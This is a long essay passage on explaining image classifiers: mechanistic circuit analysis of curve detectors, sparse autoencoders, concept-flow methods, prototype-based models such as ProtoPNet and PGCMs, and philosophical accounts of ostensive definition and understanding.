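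Neural networks are unusual because researchers know their lowest level best. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that we can read every weight exactly and repeat any experiment perfectly, and still not understand the network. We lack an algorithm-level description, which would identify the important quantities and show how the network computes one from another.

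### From a car to pixels

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) made the best-known attempt to supply such a description. They studied InceptionV1, an image classifier trained on ImageNet photographs, by examining its neurons one by one, along with the weights between them.

One neuron in the second half of the network detects cars. Its strongest inputs come from neurons in the previous layer that respond to windows and wheels, and it fires when there are windows at the top of the area it covers and wheels at the bottom. Suppose, as a made-up example, that windows have a weight of 2 at the top and −1 at the bottom, while wheels have a weight of −1 at the top and 2 at the bottom. An upright car then scores $2 + 2 = 4$, and an upside-down car scores $-1 - 1 = -2$, which the activation function turns into 0. The weights therefore encode how the parts have to be arranged, which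 a list of concepts would leave out.

To detect dog heads, the network has one pathway for heads facing left and another for heads facing right, and each inhibits the other. A later neuron responds to heads facing either way. This surprised Olah and colleagues, because the network could have detected dog heads from any jumble of eyes, fur and snout.

*Zoom In* doesn't break the wheel detector into simpler parts in the same way, so the example is missing a step. But wheels are round, and researchers have traced the detection of round shapes back through earlier layers. Circle detectors combine the outputs of curve detectors. An early layer of InceptionV1 has ten curve detectors, each of which responds to curves at a different angle. Each one draws mainly on cruder curve detectors and line detectors in the layer before. A 5 × 5 grid of weights connects a crude detector to a full one at the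 same angle, and the large positive weights in this grid form a curve. The full detector thus adds up the evidence for a short piece of curve at every point along its shape, and subtracts the evidence for pieces that bend the opposite way.

The lines and crude curves come from still simpler lines, and those come from Gabor filters, which respond to an edge or a few light and dark bands at one angle. These work directly on pixels. The simplest edge detector of this general kind covers a patch of 3 × 3 pixels and subtracts the left column from the right:

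$$s = \sum_{\text{rows}} (\text{right pixel} - \text{left pixel}).$$

If every left pixel has a brightness of 0.1 and every right pixel 0.9, the sum is $3 \times 0.8 = 2.4$. For an evenly grey patch, it is 0. The detector responds to edges, but none of its parts has to recognise anything, so the series of homunculi ends here.

### Rebuilding the curve detectors by hand

Such an explanation needs to be tested, starting with whether the neurons respond to curves at all. *Curve Detectors* (2020) reports that many of the pictures that activated one neuron most strongly contained clocks, so it might have been a clock detector, just as a stripe detector might respond to dry grass. To check, the researchers drew plain curves of different sizes and angles, and these made the neuron fire as much as 24 standard deviations above its average. Its response hardly depended on colour or on whether the shape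 was filled in. But barely visible changes to a drawing could shift the response by several standard deviations.

Ordinary photographs gave a less clear result. Nick Cammarata, one of the researchers, sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly the neuron had fired. When it fired strongly, there was nearly always a curve, but it usually fired weakly, and then he often couldn't see one. Counting every firing equally would be misleading, though. Suppose a neuron fires at strength 1 on 90 pictures without curves and at strength 30 on 10 pictures with them. Only 10% of the firings are for curves, but these account for 300 of the total strength of 390, or 77%. Measured this way, curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of the real neuron's activity. The paper attributes the other 45% to labelling mistakes and misfires, which is a lot to attribute to error, although some of the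 unexplained images did turn out to contain faint curves.

The second check is on the mechanism. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) built an artificial version of the circuit by setting its weights by hand, using only what they had learned about how the circuit works. The artificial neurons responded to drawn curves of various sizes and angles in roughly the same way as the original ones. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, regard this as a severe test, one that a wrong account would probably have failed. They also stress how short the account is. A few sentences describe a circuit with about 50,000 parameters, partly because the ten detectors are rotated copies of the same design.

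The account covers only a small part of what the network does. Unlike the originals, the hand-built detectors didn't cope with different colours and textures, and Olah and colleagues say the natural circuit has many small weights whose role they don't understand. InceptionV1 has about 10,000 neurons, according to Distill, the journal that published this work, and the account explains ten of them together with their inputs. It also doesn't cover all the network's curve detectors. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) later found more that don't correspond to single neurons.

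Still, the curve detectors are a counterexample to premise 4. The explanation of them starts with something people have a word for and ends with pixels, and the researchers tested both ends.

### Tracing concepts from layer to layer

Work like this takes thousands of hours. *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits* (2024) argues that explaining larger models will require methods that find both the features and the connections automatically. Several methods now look for concepts at more than one layer of a network, and they differ in what a link between two concepts means.

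Fel, Picard and colleagues (2023), in *CRAFT*, break a concept up when people can't make sense of it. They cut photographs of one class into crops, record each crop's activations $z$ at a late layer, and search for a few concept vectors $w_1, w_2, \ldots$ that approximately add up to the activations of every crop:

$$z \approx u_1 w_1 + u_2 w_2 + \cdots$$

The amounts $u$ and the vector entries cannot be negative. If $w_1 = (2, 1)$ and $w_2 = (1, 0)$, a crop with activations $(5, 2)$ contains two units of the first concept and one of the second. If the crops with the most of the first concept look like a mix of different things, Fel and colleagues take the top 10% of them and repeat the procedure at an earlier layer. They do this because a classifier gradually merges members of the same class, so an earlier layer may still separate things that a later one has merged. In their experiments,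 people found the resulting sub-concepts more coherent.

A sub-concept of this kind may be one of the things a concept covers rather than something the network computes the concept from. If CRAFT divided "striped" into zebra hide and deckchair fabric, we would know more about what the detector responds to, which is relevant to alignment, but not about how the detector works. In *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)*, Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis (2024) make the related complaint that CRAFT doesn't measure how much a sub-concept contributes to the concept above it.

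Kowal and colleagues' method explains concepts in later layers through concepts in earlier ones. It groups image segments into concepts separately at each layer and makes a concept activation vector (CAV) for each earlier concept. TCAV tests how a small push along such a vector affects a class score, whereas this method tests how it affects a concept in a later layer. They applied it to photographs of tow trucks in VGG16, another image classifier. Wheels and patches of asphalt in one layer contributed to "wheel on the road" in the next. At the bottom of the network, the concepts included the colour brown and lines at a certain angle. At the top, one important concept was the truck and another was its surroundings, including the road, trees and the car on tow.

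This comes closer to the circuit for cars, because the links describe effects inside the network. But it has the same problems as CAVs, since a vector for asphalt may also represent greyness or whatever else tends to be underneath wheels. People also name the concepts by looking at example segments.

The links between concepts in *ConceptFlow* are much weaker evidence. Mu, Dou and colleagues (2025) start with a fixed list of concepts, ranging from simple to complex, and score how relevant each one is to each filter. They link two concepts in neighbouring layers if their scores are strongly correlated across many images. In a small network that tells even digits from odd ones, "vertical stroke" and "curve" were linked to "cornered shape", which was linked to "digit 7".

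Correlated scores don't show that the network computes one concept from the other, even if the links look like a chain of ever simpler homunculi. Both filters process the same images, so concepts that usually occur together will tend to get a link anyway. The scores for early filters are also indirect. Mu and colleagues blend a picture of the filter's pattern into the original image and run the result through the network, so later layers help determine what an early filter seems to represent. Many links also run the wrong way, from a complex concept to a simpler one, and most of the connected pairs of filters have links in both directions. Mu and colleagues suggest that simple and complex concepts refine each other, but information only travels forward in these networks. It seems more likely that many of the links don't reflect how the network builds its concepts.

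Mu and colleagues tested whether the linked connections matter. When they deleted close to 30% of the connections in the digit network, choosing the linked ones, accuracy fell from 99.6% to about 50%, no better than guessing. Deleting nearly 95% of the unlinked connections left it at around 60%. On a second task, telling carnivores from herbivores, deleting linked connections lowered accuracy to 40%. Because this is worse than guessing, they take it to show that the deletions disrupted the network's reasoning. But the two answers were split about 60 to 40, so a broken network that always gave the rarer answer would also score 40%. A connection can also be important without carrying the concept that its label mentions.

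Wang and Paschke (2026), in *Concept Flow Models*, describe a different method with a similar name. It arranges the classes in a tree and gives each branching point its own short list of concepts. To recognise a cat, the model first uses "fur texture" and "facial markings" to choose animals over vehicles, then "pointed ears" to rule out frogs and birds, and finally whiskers to rule out dogs. Before a final adjustment, the probability of "cat" is the product of the probabilities along the path. If these are 0.95, 0.8 and 0.7, the product is about 0.53.

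On a standard set of photographs in ten classes, the tree used an average of 7 concepts per class and was right 91.6% of the time. A comparable concept bottleneck model (CBM) without a tree used 58 and was right 90.9% of the time. When Wang and Paschke replaced the concepts with random words, accuracy fell to 76.5% for the tree but only to 89.2% for an ordinary CBM, so the tree benefits less from meaningless concepts. The tree improves the step from concept to class, but the step from image to concept is as obscure as before because CLIP computes every concept score. For one photograph of a belted kingfisher, the model relied on "orange streaks" that weren't in the picture.

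### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

Explaining a detector through its parts works best when each part responds to one kind of thing, and many neurons don't. Olah and colleagues describe a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They found no subtle property that these share. If we used this neuron in an explanation, we could say only that the network detected a cat or a car, which is hardly a coherent concept.

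InceptionV1 has a neuron for cars in one layer, but in the next layer it spreads the information about cars over several neurons that mainly respond to dogs. Olah and colleagues call this superposition and think it saves neurons. As long as cars and dogs rarely appear together, later layers can distinguish activity caused by cars from activity caused by dogs.

If a feature is spread over many neurons, researchers can look for it as a direction in activation space. A sparse autoencoder does this without labels. It is a small network that learns a long list of directions $d_1, d_2, \ldots$ and describes each set of activations as a sum of a few of them. Training minimises

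$$\Big\| z - \sum_k f_k d_k \Big\|^2 + \lambda \sum_k f_k,$$

where the amounts $f_k$ can't be negative. The first term penalises a description that doesn't match the activations, and the second penalises one that uses too much of too many features.

Suppose a layer has two neurons but represents three things, with dogs at $(1, 0)$, cats at $(0, 1)$ and cars at $(0.6, 0.8)$. A photograph produces the activations $(1.2, 1.6)$. We could describe this as 1.2 units of dog and 1.6 of cat, or as 2 units of car. Both descriptions are exact, but training favours the car because its amount is 2, while the dog and cat amounts add up to 2.8. Someone who looked at the neurons one at a time would report a dog and a cat.

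Gorton trained sparse autoencoders on the early layers of InceptionV1. The autoencoders separated some of the mixed neurons into features with a single meaning. Gorton also found additional curve detectors that fill gaps in the range of angles the ten neurons cover. So the objection from mixed neurons is partly an objection to using neurons as the parts.

Sparse features have disappointed in some practical uses, however. In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott report that Google DeepMind made this research a lower priority in March 2025. In one of DeepMind's tests, sparse autoencoders were worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in what users wrote. The result suggests that the features missed some information present in the activations, though, as with probes, how well they detect something doesn't settle whether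 they help to explain the network.

An attribution graph shows how sparse features connect to one another. To build one for a single input, researchers replace parts of the network with a more readable substitute made of sparse features, calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer, and discard the weak links. The best-known examples come from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), in which Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues studied Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked it to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas led to features for Texas, which combined with features for capital cities to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the answer became "Sacramento", which is good evidence that the model had used the Texas features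 to reach its original answer.

They found the graphs satisfying for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then the graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. An encyclopedia article, *Circuit (neural network)*, quotes their remark that the model's workings "can apparently only be faithfully described using an overwhelmingly large causal graph." Each graph also explains only one answer, so a graph for one zebra photograph wouldn't show how the network detects stripes on a shirt.

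### Names at every level

Even with a complete circuit, we still have to work out which concept each part detects. If we explain the car detector by citing a wheel detector and a window detector, a critic can ask whether the wheel detector responds to wheels or to any dark circle, such as a dinner plate. The same question applies to the window detector, so we now have two questions about alignment instead of one about "car", and each further layer adds more.

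The car neuron multiplies the same inputs by the same weights whatever we call those inputs. If we have misnamed the wheel detector, the claim that the network detected wheels is false, but the rest of the explanation may only need a better name for that detector. Researchers sometimes have to invent a name. Olah and colleagues found neurons that respond to fine detail on one side and a smooth area on the other, which helps to find the edge of an object against a blurred background. They called these high-low frequency detectors.

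The alignment question also becomes easier to answer for simpler parts. Researchers can draw curves of nearly every size and angle and see how a curve detector responds, but they can't test a wheel detector on every possible wheel. At the lowest level the question disappears, because someone who knows that a score is the right column of pixels minus the left can predict it for any patch without the word "edge". So the question returns at each level only until the lowest is reached.

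Knowing how a detector is built from simpler parts can also help settle what it detects. For example, someone could have predicted from the weights alone that the earlier stripe detector would fire on picket fences. This is much harder for wheel and car-window detectors, because each depends on many features that need checking first. In practice, researchers name the higher detectors by looking at what makes them fire, much as anyone else would.

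### Whether to expect mechanistic explanations

The philosophers Kästner and Crook think researchers should look for such explanations anyway. Most methods for explaining AI systems answer a particular question about a particular output. This can be enough for some purposes, but they argue that we need to know how a system works as a whole to predict what it will do with unfamiliar inputs. One of their examples is CLIP, which misclassified an apple when researchers stuck a label with the word "phone" on it. A heat map would highlight the label, but wouldn't explain why CLIP relied on the writing instead of the fruit. Researchers found the explanation by studying the inside of the network, where some neurons respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. Knowing this, we can expect the same mistake with other objects. The word "striped" on a T-shirt could presumably also raise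 a "striped" score taken from CLIP.

Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that this research is unlikely to succeed. Large neural networks are complex systems, like the weather, and meteorologists don't forecast by tracking every molecule. A leading model's weights take up terabytes, so we shouldn't expect a paragraph to explain what they do. If it could, a far smaller model would probably have been enough. A short explanation has to leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. They cite neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could determine whether a picture contains a pedestrian, people would have solved that problem ages ago.

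They also point to earlier results from language models. Researchers thought they had found what one neuron in BERT responds to, but the pattern disappeared when they used a different collection of sentences. In Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, finding the components involved in one task took months, and those components performed worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

Kästner and Crook answer the argument from complexity by saying that nobody has to examine every parameter. Networks repeat the same patterns, as with the rotated copies of the curve detector, and some of the work can be automated. They also say that an explanation needn't go "all the way down" to be useful. This agrees with Machamer, Darden and Craver and weakens the comparison with the weather. Meteorologists ignore molecules but still explain a storm by how fronts and pressure systems interact.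 Both sides could accept an explanation of a network at a similar level, if there is one.

The main disagreement is over whether people can understand the algorithms that networks learn. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call it a conjecture that they can, and hold that mechanistic research can't succeed unless it is true. Kästner and Crook think that systems vary in how easily they divide into parts, and that only trying will show how far a given network can be divided. The curve detectors give some support to each side. A few sentences were enough to rebuild 50,000 parameters' worth of curve detection, which Hinton's remark might have led us to think impossible. But the rebuilt version couldn't handle varied colours and textures, which are the untidy cases that Hendrycks and Hiscott expect a short account to lose.

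Their alternative, representation engineering, works from the top down. Researchers find patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to something like honesty, and strengthen or weaken them to change how a model behaves. This can be useful without any account of how the network produces the pattern. But such a pattern is closely related to a concept activation vector, and we have to ask the same question about whether it is named correctly. If we don't look at the mechanism, we can only answer that with more testing.

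Explaining how a classifier detects stripes is a much smaller task than explaining a whole language model. It only requires explaining the parts that feed into one score, and those may be few and close to the pixels. The explanation might cover clear, well-lit stripes but not stripes in shadow. It could still show that the detector doesn't depend on dry grass, but it wouldn't tell us whether to trust the score for a zebra at dusk.

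## Explaining a concept through example images

A series of explanations could also end in pictures. If someone asks what "striped" means in the model's explanations, its designer can show a few example images and answer that the model classifies anything that looks like them as striped. People teach words such as "ochre" this way, and the answer cites no further concept. But it relies on which images the model treats as similar, which researchers had already studied in an older kind of network.

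### "This looks like that"

*This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced the prototypical part network, or ProtoPNet, which classifies a picture by comparing its parts with parts of training pictures. In an example from the survey *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), the explanation is that a bird is a clay-colored sparrow because its head and wing bars look like those of particular sparrows in the training set. Training requires a class label for each picture, but no labels for heads or wings.

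Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025), in *This looks like what?*, a survey of such models, describe the steps. A convolutional network turns the picture into a grid of vectors, one for each region. The model also stores a set of vectors called prototypes, often ten for each bird species. It finds the region closest to each prototype, converts the distance into a similarity score, and adds up the weighted scores for each class. At one stage of training, the designers replace every prototype with the vector of the nearest training patch, so there is always a real patch to show. If $d$ is the distance and $\epsilon$ a small constant, the usual score is

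$$s = \log\frac{d^2 + 1}{d^2 + \epsilon}.$$

With $\epsilon = 0.0001$, an exact match scores 9.2, and a region at distance 1 scores 0.69.

Husserl's objection to overall similarity is sound here, although it failed against a detector with fixed weights. In the earlier example, a red square and a green triangle were both at distance 1 from a red triangle. If the red triangle is the prototype, both score 0.69, although the square matches it in colour and the green triangle matches it in shape. Elhadri and colleagues list this ambiguity among the unsolved problems of prototype models.

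A reader will also assume that the network measures similarity roughly as they do. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, showed that it need not. When they added noise too faint for people to see, a ProtoPNet matched a prototype of a bird's head to a bird's stomach, while still naming the right species. In a second experiment, they heavily compressed the photographs of half the species before training. Compressed test photographs of those species matched their prototypes well, but the uncompressed versions matched much less well, although people can hardly tell the two apart. The network had apparently learned to use traces of the compression, which nobody could have guessed from the bird pictures shown as explanations.

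People and networks disagree about ordinary pictures too, not just the noise designed to fool the network in the first experiment. *HIVE* (2021), a set of experiments on how people use explanations, found a correlation of only 0.06 between people's similarity ratings and those of ProtoTree, a relative of ProtoPNet. Later designs haven't clearly improved on this. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) had people compare 1,156 pairs of prototypes and matched patches, and all but one of the newer methods did worse than ProtoPNet.

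Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, gave bird classifiers prototypes from photographs of cars. They replaced each prototype in the trained networks with the car patch whose vector was closest to it, then trained the networks a little more. Accuracy fell only from 86.1% to 83.6% and from 87.2% to 85.7% in the two larger networks, but it fell by almost seven percentage points in the smallest. In one network, the strongest evidence that a bird was a least auklet was the similarity between its eye and a headlight.

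Baniecki and Biecek picked car patches that were close to the original prototypes, so this doesn't show that those prototypes were meaningless. But the network can evidently work well with examples that make no sense to a person, much as post-hoc concept bottleneck models (CBMs) could work with random directions.

### A table of pictures and concepts

A ProtoPNet's prototypes have no names, and its training doesn't tie them to human concepts. Colamonaco and colleagues add names by training their Prototype-Grounded Concept Models (PGCMs) on concept labels as well as class labels. They think a heat map can't provide the low-level grounding that ordinary CBMs lack, because it explains only one prediction.

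We can always list the training pictures to which a CBM gives its highest "striped" scores, so the complaint that users can't check its concepts is slightly overstated. Those pictures illustrate what the model counts as striped, but the model doesn't use them when it scores a new picture. A PGCM, by contrast, uses its stored examples in every concept prediction.

The model works in four steps:

1. A segmentation network cuts the picture into parts and blanks out everything else. For faces, the parts are skin, hair, lips and nose.
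2. An encoder turns each part into a vector $z$, and the *prototype selector* compares this with the vector $e_j$ of every prototype.
3. A *concept decoder* gives each prototype a probability for every concept, and the part inherits a weighted average of these.
4. The model rounds the results to 0 or 1 and predicts the class from them.

The weights in the third step come from the selector, which computes

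$$q_j = \frac{\exp(\text{sim}(z, e_j))}{\sum_k \exp(\text{sim}(z, e_k))}.$$

Suppose three prototypes show a zebra's flank, a brown horse's flank and some grass. A new part has similarities of 3, 1 and 0 to them, so the weights are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. If the concept decoder gives "striped" a probability of 0.95 for the zebra's flank and 0.05 for the other two, the new part's probability of being striped is 0.81, which the model rounds to 1.

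An *image decoder* turns each prototype's vector into a picture. Some early prototype networks had one too, but ProtoPNet dropped it. With both decoders, Colamonaco and colleagues can make a "concept alignment table", where each row pairs a prototype's picture with its concepts. One row from their artificial scenes shows an object with the concepts "small", "cyan", "sphere" and "metal".

The table also yields a definition of each concept. If only the prototypes with pictures $x_1$ and $x_2$ are red, then

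$$C_{\text{red}} \text{ is active} \iff (\text{looks like } x_1) \lor (\text{looks like } x_2).$$

"Looks like $x_1$" here means "looks more like $x_1$ than like the other prototypes", because the selector's weights depend only on the differences between similarities. Similarities of −7, −9 and −10 give the same weights as 3, 1 and 0. A part that resembles nothing in the table therefore still gets its concepts from whichever prototype it resembles most, and a picket fence may count as striped because no other row matches it better.

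Two safeguards are meant to keep the pictures honest. A prototype's vector could contain information that its picture lacks, so that a picture of a plain flank stood for a striped one. To prevent this, the model decodes the vector into a picture and uses only what the encoder gets back from that picture:

$$e'_j = f_{\text{enc}}(f_{\text{image}}(e_j)).$$

Anything missing from the picture is not passed on. The second safeguard deals with decoded pictures that don't look like anything real. Halfway through training, Colamonaco and colleagues replace each prototype with the most similar part of a training picture, then keep these pictures fixed.

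The training loss is also lower when a prototype's picture resembles the part pixel by pixel, so "looks like" is partly tied to visible appearance as well as to the concept labels.

### Accuracy and corrections

Colamonaco and colleagues compared PGCMs with ordinary CBMs on three datasets, each with its own task: adding two coloured digits; predicting whether a celebrity was labelled young, attractive and male; and naming the species of the CUB birds. The concept accuracies are balanced, so present and absent concepts count equally.

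| Dataset | Prototypes | Concepts, CBM | Concepts, PGCM | Answers, CBM | Answers, PGCM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 30 | 99.2% | 99.2% | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| Faces | 120 | 81.3% | 78.5% | 84.0% | 83.0% |
| Birds | 350 | 89.9% | 90.0% | 63.6% | 63.4% |

So sending every prediction through a limited set of examples cost little accuracy, except for a small loss on faces.

The table of prototypes also lets people correct the model in a new way, by removing or editing rows. In one experiment, 30% of the 3s in the training data were labelled "1" and 30% of the 4s were labelled "8", so some rows paired a picture with the wrong digit. Removing those rows raised concept accuracy on correctly labelled test pictures from 92.9% to 96.9%, and correcting the concepts in them raised it from 92.8% to 97.8%. An ordinary CBM has no rows to edit, so its designers would have to find the bad labels and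 retrain it.

This is good evidence that the table is part of how the model works, but weaker evidence that people will find the errors. A 3 labelled "1" is hard to miss, and Colamonaco and colleagues didn't run a user study. In *HIVE*, volunteers who saw ProtoPNet's explanations accepted 53.6% of its wrong predictions as correct.

A person can also correct a single prediction. If they set "striped" to 1, the model can discard every prototype that isn't striped, which may change its other concepts too. This helped a lot on birds and somewhat on digits, but on faces it was better to change only that concept.

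### What an example leaves open

Colamonaco and colleagues compare their table to the semantics of the logician Alfred Tarski, in which an explicit correspondence between symbols and things fixes what the symbols mean. In a PGCM, the concepts are the symbols and the prototypes are the things. The comparison is fair for the table itself, but the table lists only the prototypes to which "red" applies. To apply the word to a new photograph, the model has to compare the photograph with the prototypes, and Tarski's semantics has nothing that corresponds to this step.

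Philosophers call explaining a word by pointing at examples *ostensive definition*, and they have long known that it can go wrong. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines someone defining "two" by pointing at two nuts. The listener might take "two" to name that particular group of nuts. Pointing works much better if the listener already knows that the word is for a number, or a colour, but then the explanation relies on that knowledge as well as on the examples.

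In *Word and Object* (1960), W. V. Quine imagines a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit", "undetached rabbit part" or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit". Pointing at more rabbits won't show which is right, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at an undetached part of it and a stage of its life.

Quine's problem need not worry someone reading an explanation of a classifier, because if two meanings of "striped" fit exactly the same pictures, the reader will make the same predictions with either. Wittgenstein's problem is more serious because the candidate meanings fit different pictures. A picture of a zebra's flank also shows something furry, black and white, and part of an animal. If the picture stands for "striped" in the table, a reader can't tell from that row whether a deckchair would count.

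Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *This Looks Like Those*, describe the same difficulty with prototypes, where a user may have to ask whether the network is comparing colour or shape. They address this by showing several patches for each prototype. A ProtoPNet explained its recognition of a male ruby-throated hummingbird with a single patch that included a red throat, which suggested that the red mattered. In their version of the network, the patches for a similar prototype had red or grey throats, so the prototype seemed to represent the grey head and where it meets the body.

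Ma and colleagues also asked about 50 people per method to guess, from the explanations alone, which of two species the network had chosen. People were right 62.1% of the time with several patches and 51.5% of the time with one. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the meaning still depends on how the viewer interprets the pictures.

A PGCM's table gives the reader more evidence of what a concept means, because it includes pictures without the concept as well as pictures with it. The prototypes for "brown hair" show various hairstyles, so Colamonaco and colleagues conclude that hairstyle doesn't matter. To rule out fur as the meaning of "striped", the table would need to show something striped without fur, or something furry without stripes.

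The number of rows needed can grow quickly. Objects in the artificial scenes have one of three shapes, eight colours, two sizes and two materials, which makes 96 combinations. The model did best with 100 prototypes, enough for one per combination. Ten more yes-or-no properties would raise the number of combinations to 98,304, and a table short enough to read would have to leave most of them out.

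Changing the picture is another way to find out which feature matters. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) measures how much characteristics such as colour and shape matter to a prototype. If a zebra still matches the prototype after someone recolours its black stripes brown, black isn't essential to the match. Such a test gives evidence about how the model compares the examples, which the examples alone can't provide.

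### How the model decides what looks alike

In a later essay, "Natural Kinds" (1969), Quine suggests that people can learn words from a few examples because they share a sense of which things are similar. A child who has seen a few yellow things will apply "yellow" to new things in much the same way as its teachers. A PGCM's encoder has to supply this sense of similarity, and it is a neural network whose workings nobody has explained.

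Comparing pictures pixel by pixel would help because it is too simple to need explaining, but it could rate plain grey as closer to a striped picture than the same stripes slightly shifted. Take a strip of stripes four pixels long, with brightness $(0, 1, 0, 1)$. Moving the stripes along by one pixel gives $(1, 0, 1, 0)$, and the sum of the squared differences between the two strips is 4. Between the original strip and a plain grey one, $(0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$, the sum is only 1.

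A useful encoder must therefore learn to detect stripes wherever they fall in the image, which is most of what a stripe detector has to do. In Dennett's terms, the homunculus who judges that "this looks like that" isn't much stupider than the one who judges that "this is striped". The opaque step now lies between the picture and the prototype instead of between the picture and the concept.

The grounding problem is also smaller in a PGCM, at least when the segmentation works. Suppose dry grass raises the "striped" score. In an ordinary CBM, the reader sees only a high number. In a PGCM, the grass and the animal can be separate parts, and the grass is blanked out when the model matches the animal to a prototype, so it can't affect that match. If the model matches the grass itself to a striped prototype, the explanation will show a patch of grass beside a zebra's flank, and the reader can see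 the mistake.

The safeguards don't guarantee that people can tell from a picture what the model treats as similar to it. Re-encoding ensures that the picture contains the prototype's information, but not that a person can see it. The compression traces that misled readers of Hoffmann and colleagues' ProtoPNets were in the pictures too. The encoder also keeps learning after the prototype pictures are fixed, so what the model treats as similar to a picture can change while the picture stays the same.

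On CUB, much of the improvement disappears. Colamonaco and colleagues skipped segmentation and treated each whole photograph as a single part. Instead of the pictures, they gave the PGCM vectors from an ordinary network they had already trained to predict species and concepts. "Curved beak" then means roughly "looks like one of these photographs of whole birds", and the model can use the rest of the bird. If the labels describe whole species, as they usually do on CUB, a model can do well by matching each photograph to a bird of the same species and copying its concepts. This might also be why correcting one concept helped so much on birds, since discarding the prototypes that conflict with the correction narrows down the species.

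Editing the table can't fix the encoder either. If the encoder gives fences and zebra flanks nearly the same vector, both will select the same row. Removing "striped" from that row fixes the error for fences but also removes the correct label from zebras, and adding a picture of a fence as a new row won't separate them.

A person can still correct the steps after the comparison. The table for faces has 120 prototypes, few enough for one person to look through, and each shows a piece of a real photograph next to the concepts the model attaches to it. Someone who finds "brown hair" beside a picture of blond hair can change the entry, and the correction will apply to every later face for which the model selects that prototype.

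## When a concept can be left unexplained

Several philosophers hold that how far an explanation must go depends on what people want it for. Someone who corrects "brown hair" in a table of prototypes doesn't need to know how the encoder compares faces. They might need to know this if they were deciding whether to use the same model on passport photographs, because the encoder may treat those pictures differently.

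### Understanding as successful use

Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI*, argues that researchers should stop trying to define "explanation" for AI systems and ask instead whether a method helps people understand them. By understanding he means the ability to use what one knows, such as to predict what a system would do with a different input, repair it, or game it. What counts as success depends on the person. A doctor estimating a patient's risk of stroke may need only a short list of if-then rules, while a scientist would need a detailed account of causes.

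On this view, we have to explain how a network detects stripes only if someone needs to know this for their task. This fits with Lipton's benign why-regress, but Páez asks for more than a cause. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Henk de Regt, a student correctly says that carbon dioxide causes global warming but doesn't know about the greenhouse effect. The student knows the cause but doesn't understand the warming. By the same standard, a person who knows only that stripes led to the answer "zebra" doesn't understand the answer. But that person may be missing how the "striped" score combines with the other scores, rather than how the network computes it.

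Páez also rejects the view of Erasmus and colleagues that a full list of a network's weights would explain its answer. His better reason is that the list doesn't help anyone see how a change in the picture would affect the answer. He also says that nobody can verify the weights in the hidden layers, because many different sets of weights would predict equally well. This reason is weak, because researchers can read the weights of the network they have.

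*Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* (Zerilli, 2022) focuses on people who want to know whether a decision was justified. Zerilli imagines a town council that bans tall buildings. Knowing that the councillors wanted to protect the area's recreational facilities would be much more useful than scanning their brains at crucial moments before the vote. He thinks a similar explanation is often enough for a machine's decision, provided it is short enough to follow and lets us predict the system's other decisions much better than by guessing. Such an explanation can leave out most of what happens inside the network, or even misdescribe it.

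### Explanation or rationalisation

Critics object that an explanation misdescribing the network is only a rationalisation. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, sets out this objection for methods such as LIME, which makes many small changes to an input, records how the model's answers change, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. The weighted sum works differently from the network and sometimes gives a different answer. The critics conclude that it probably provides little understanding of the network. Boris Babic and colleagues call what it provides "ersatz understanding".

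Fleisher accepts both facts about LIME but not the conclusion, because the same facts are true of good scientific models. The ideal gas law, $PV = nRT$, relates a gas's pressure and volume to its amount and temperature by treating the molecules as though they never interact. They do, and a more complicated equation predicts more accurately. Students still learn about gases from the simple law, partly because it shows them that the interactions often hardly matter. LIME likewise gives some features no weight, from which the reader can learn that small changes to them would hardly affect the classifier's answer.

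This is a good defence of simplifying, but it doesn't cover a wrong name. Physicists know that molecules interact and roughly when this matters. A reader who sees "striped" has no such warning if the score follows dry grass instead. Fleisher sets a similar limit himself. If a bank tells an applicant that her income was too low, her income must actually have driven the decision. Many concept bottleneck models (CBMs) compute exactly a weighted sum of concept scores, so the objection applies to the names of the scores and not to the step from concept to class.

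### How people explain their own choices

A zoo visitor who says "that's a zebra, because it has stripes" can't say how her eyes and brain detected the stripes, and nobody thinks this makes her explanation worse. Zerilli argues that when a machine takes over a person's job, we should normally ask for the same kind of explanation we would accept from the person. Brains are at least as hard to understand as neural networks, so it would be odd to require an explanation of how the stripes were detected only when a machine detected them.

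The comparison is fair with respect to mechanisms, but we accept the visitor's explanation because we have good evidence that she uses "striped" to mean what we mean. Adults correct children who misuse the word, shops sell striped shirts to people who ask for them, and anyone who called dry grass striped would soon learn that this was wrong. These checks cover flags, lawns, fish and wallpaper, in both good and bad light. A model's stripe detector may have passed only one test, on images from the same dataset as its training images.

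We can also infer less from a network's success on such a test than from a person's. Freiesleben discusses a well-known case in which noise too faint to see made a classifier label a panda as a gibbon. If a person can name the animals in a hundred photographs, we can count on her not to make that mistake in the next one, because we know from long experience what kinds of mistakes people make.

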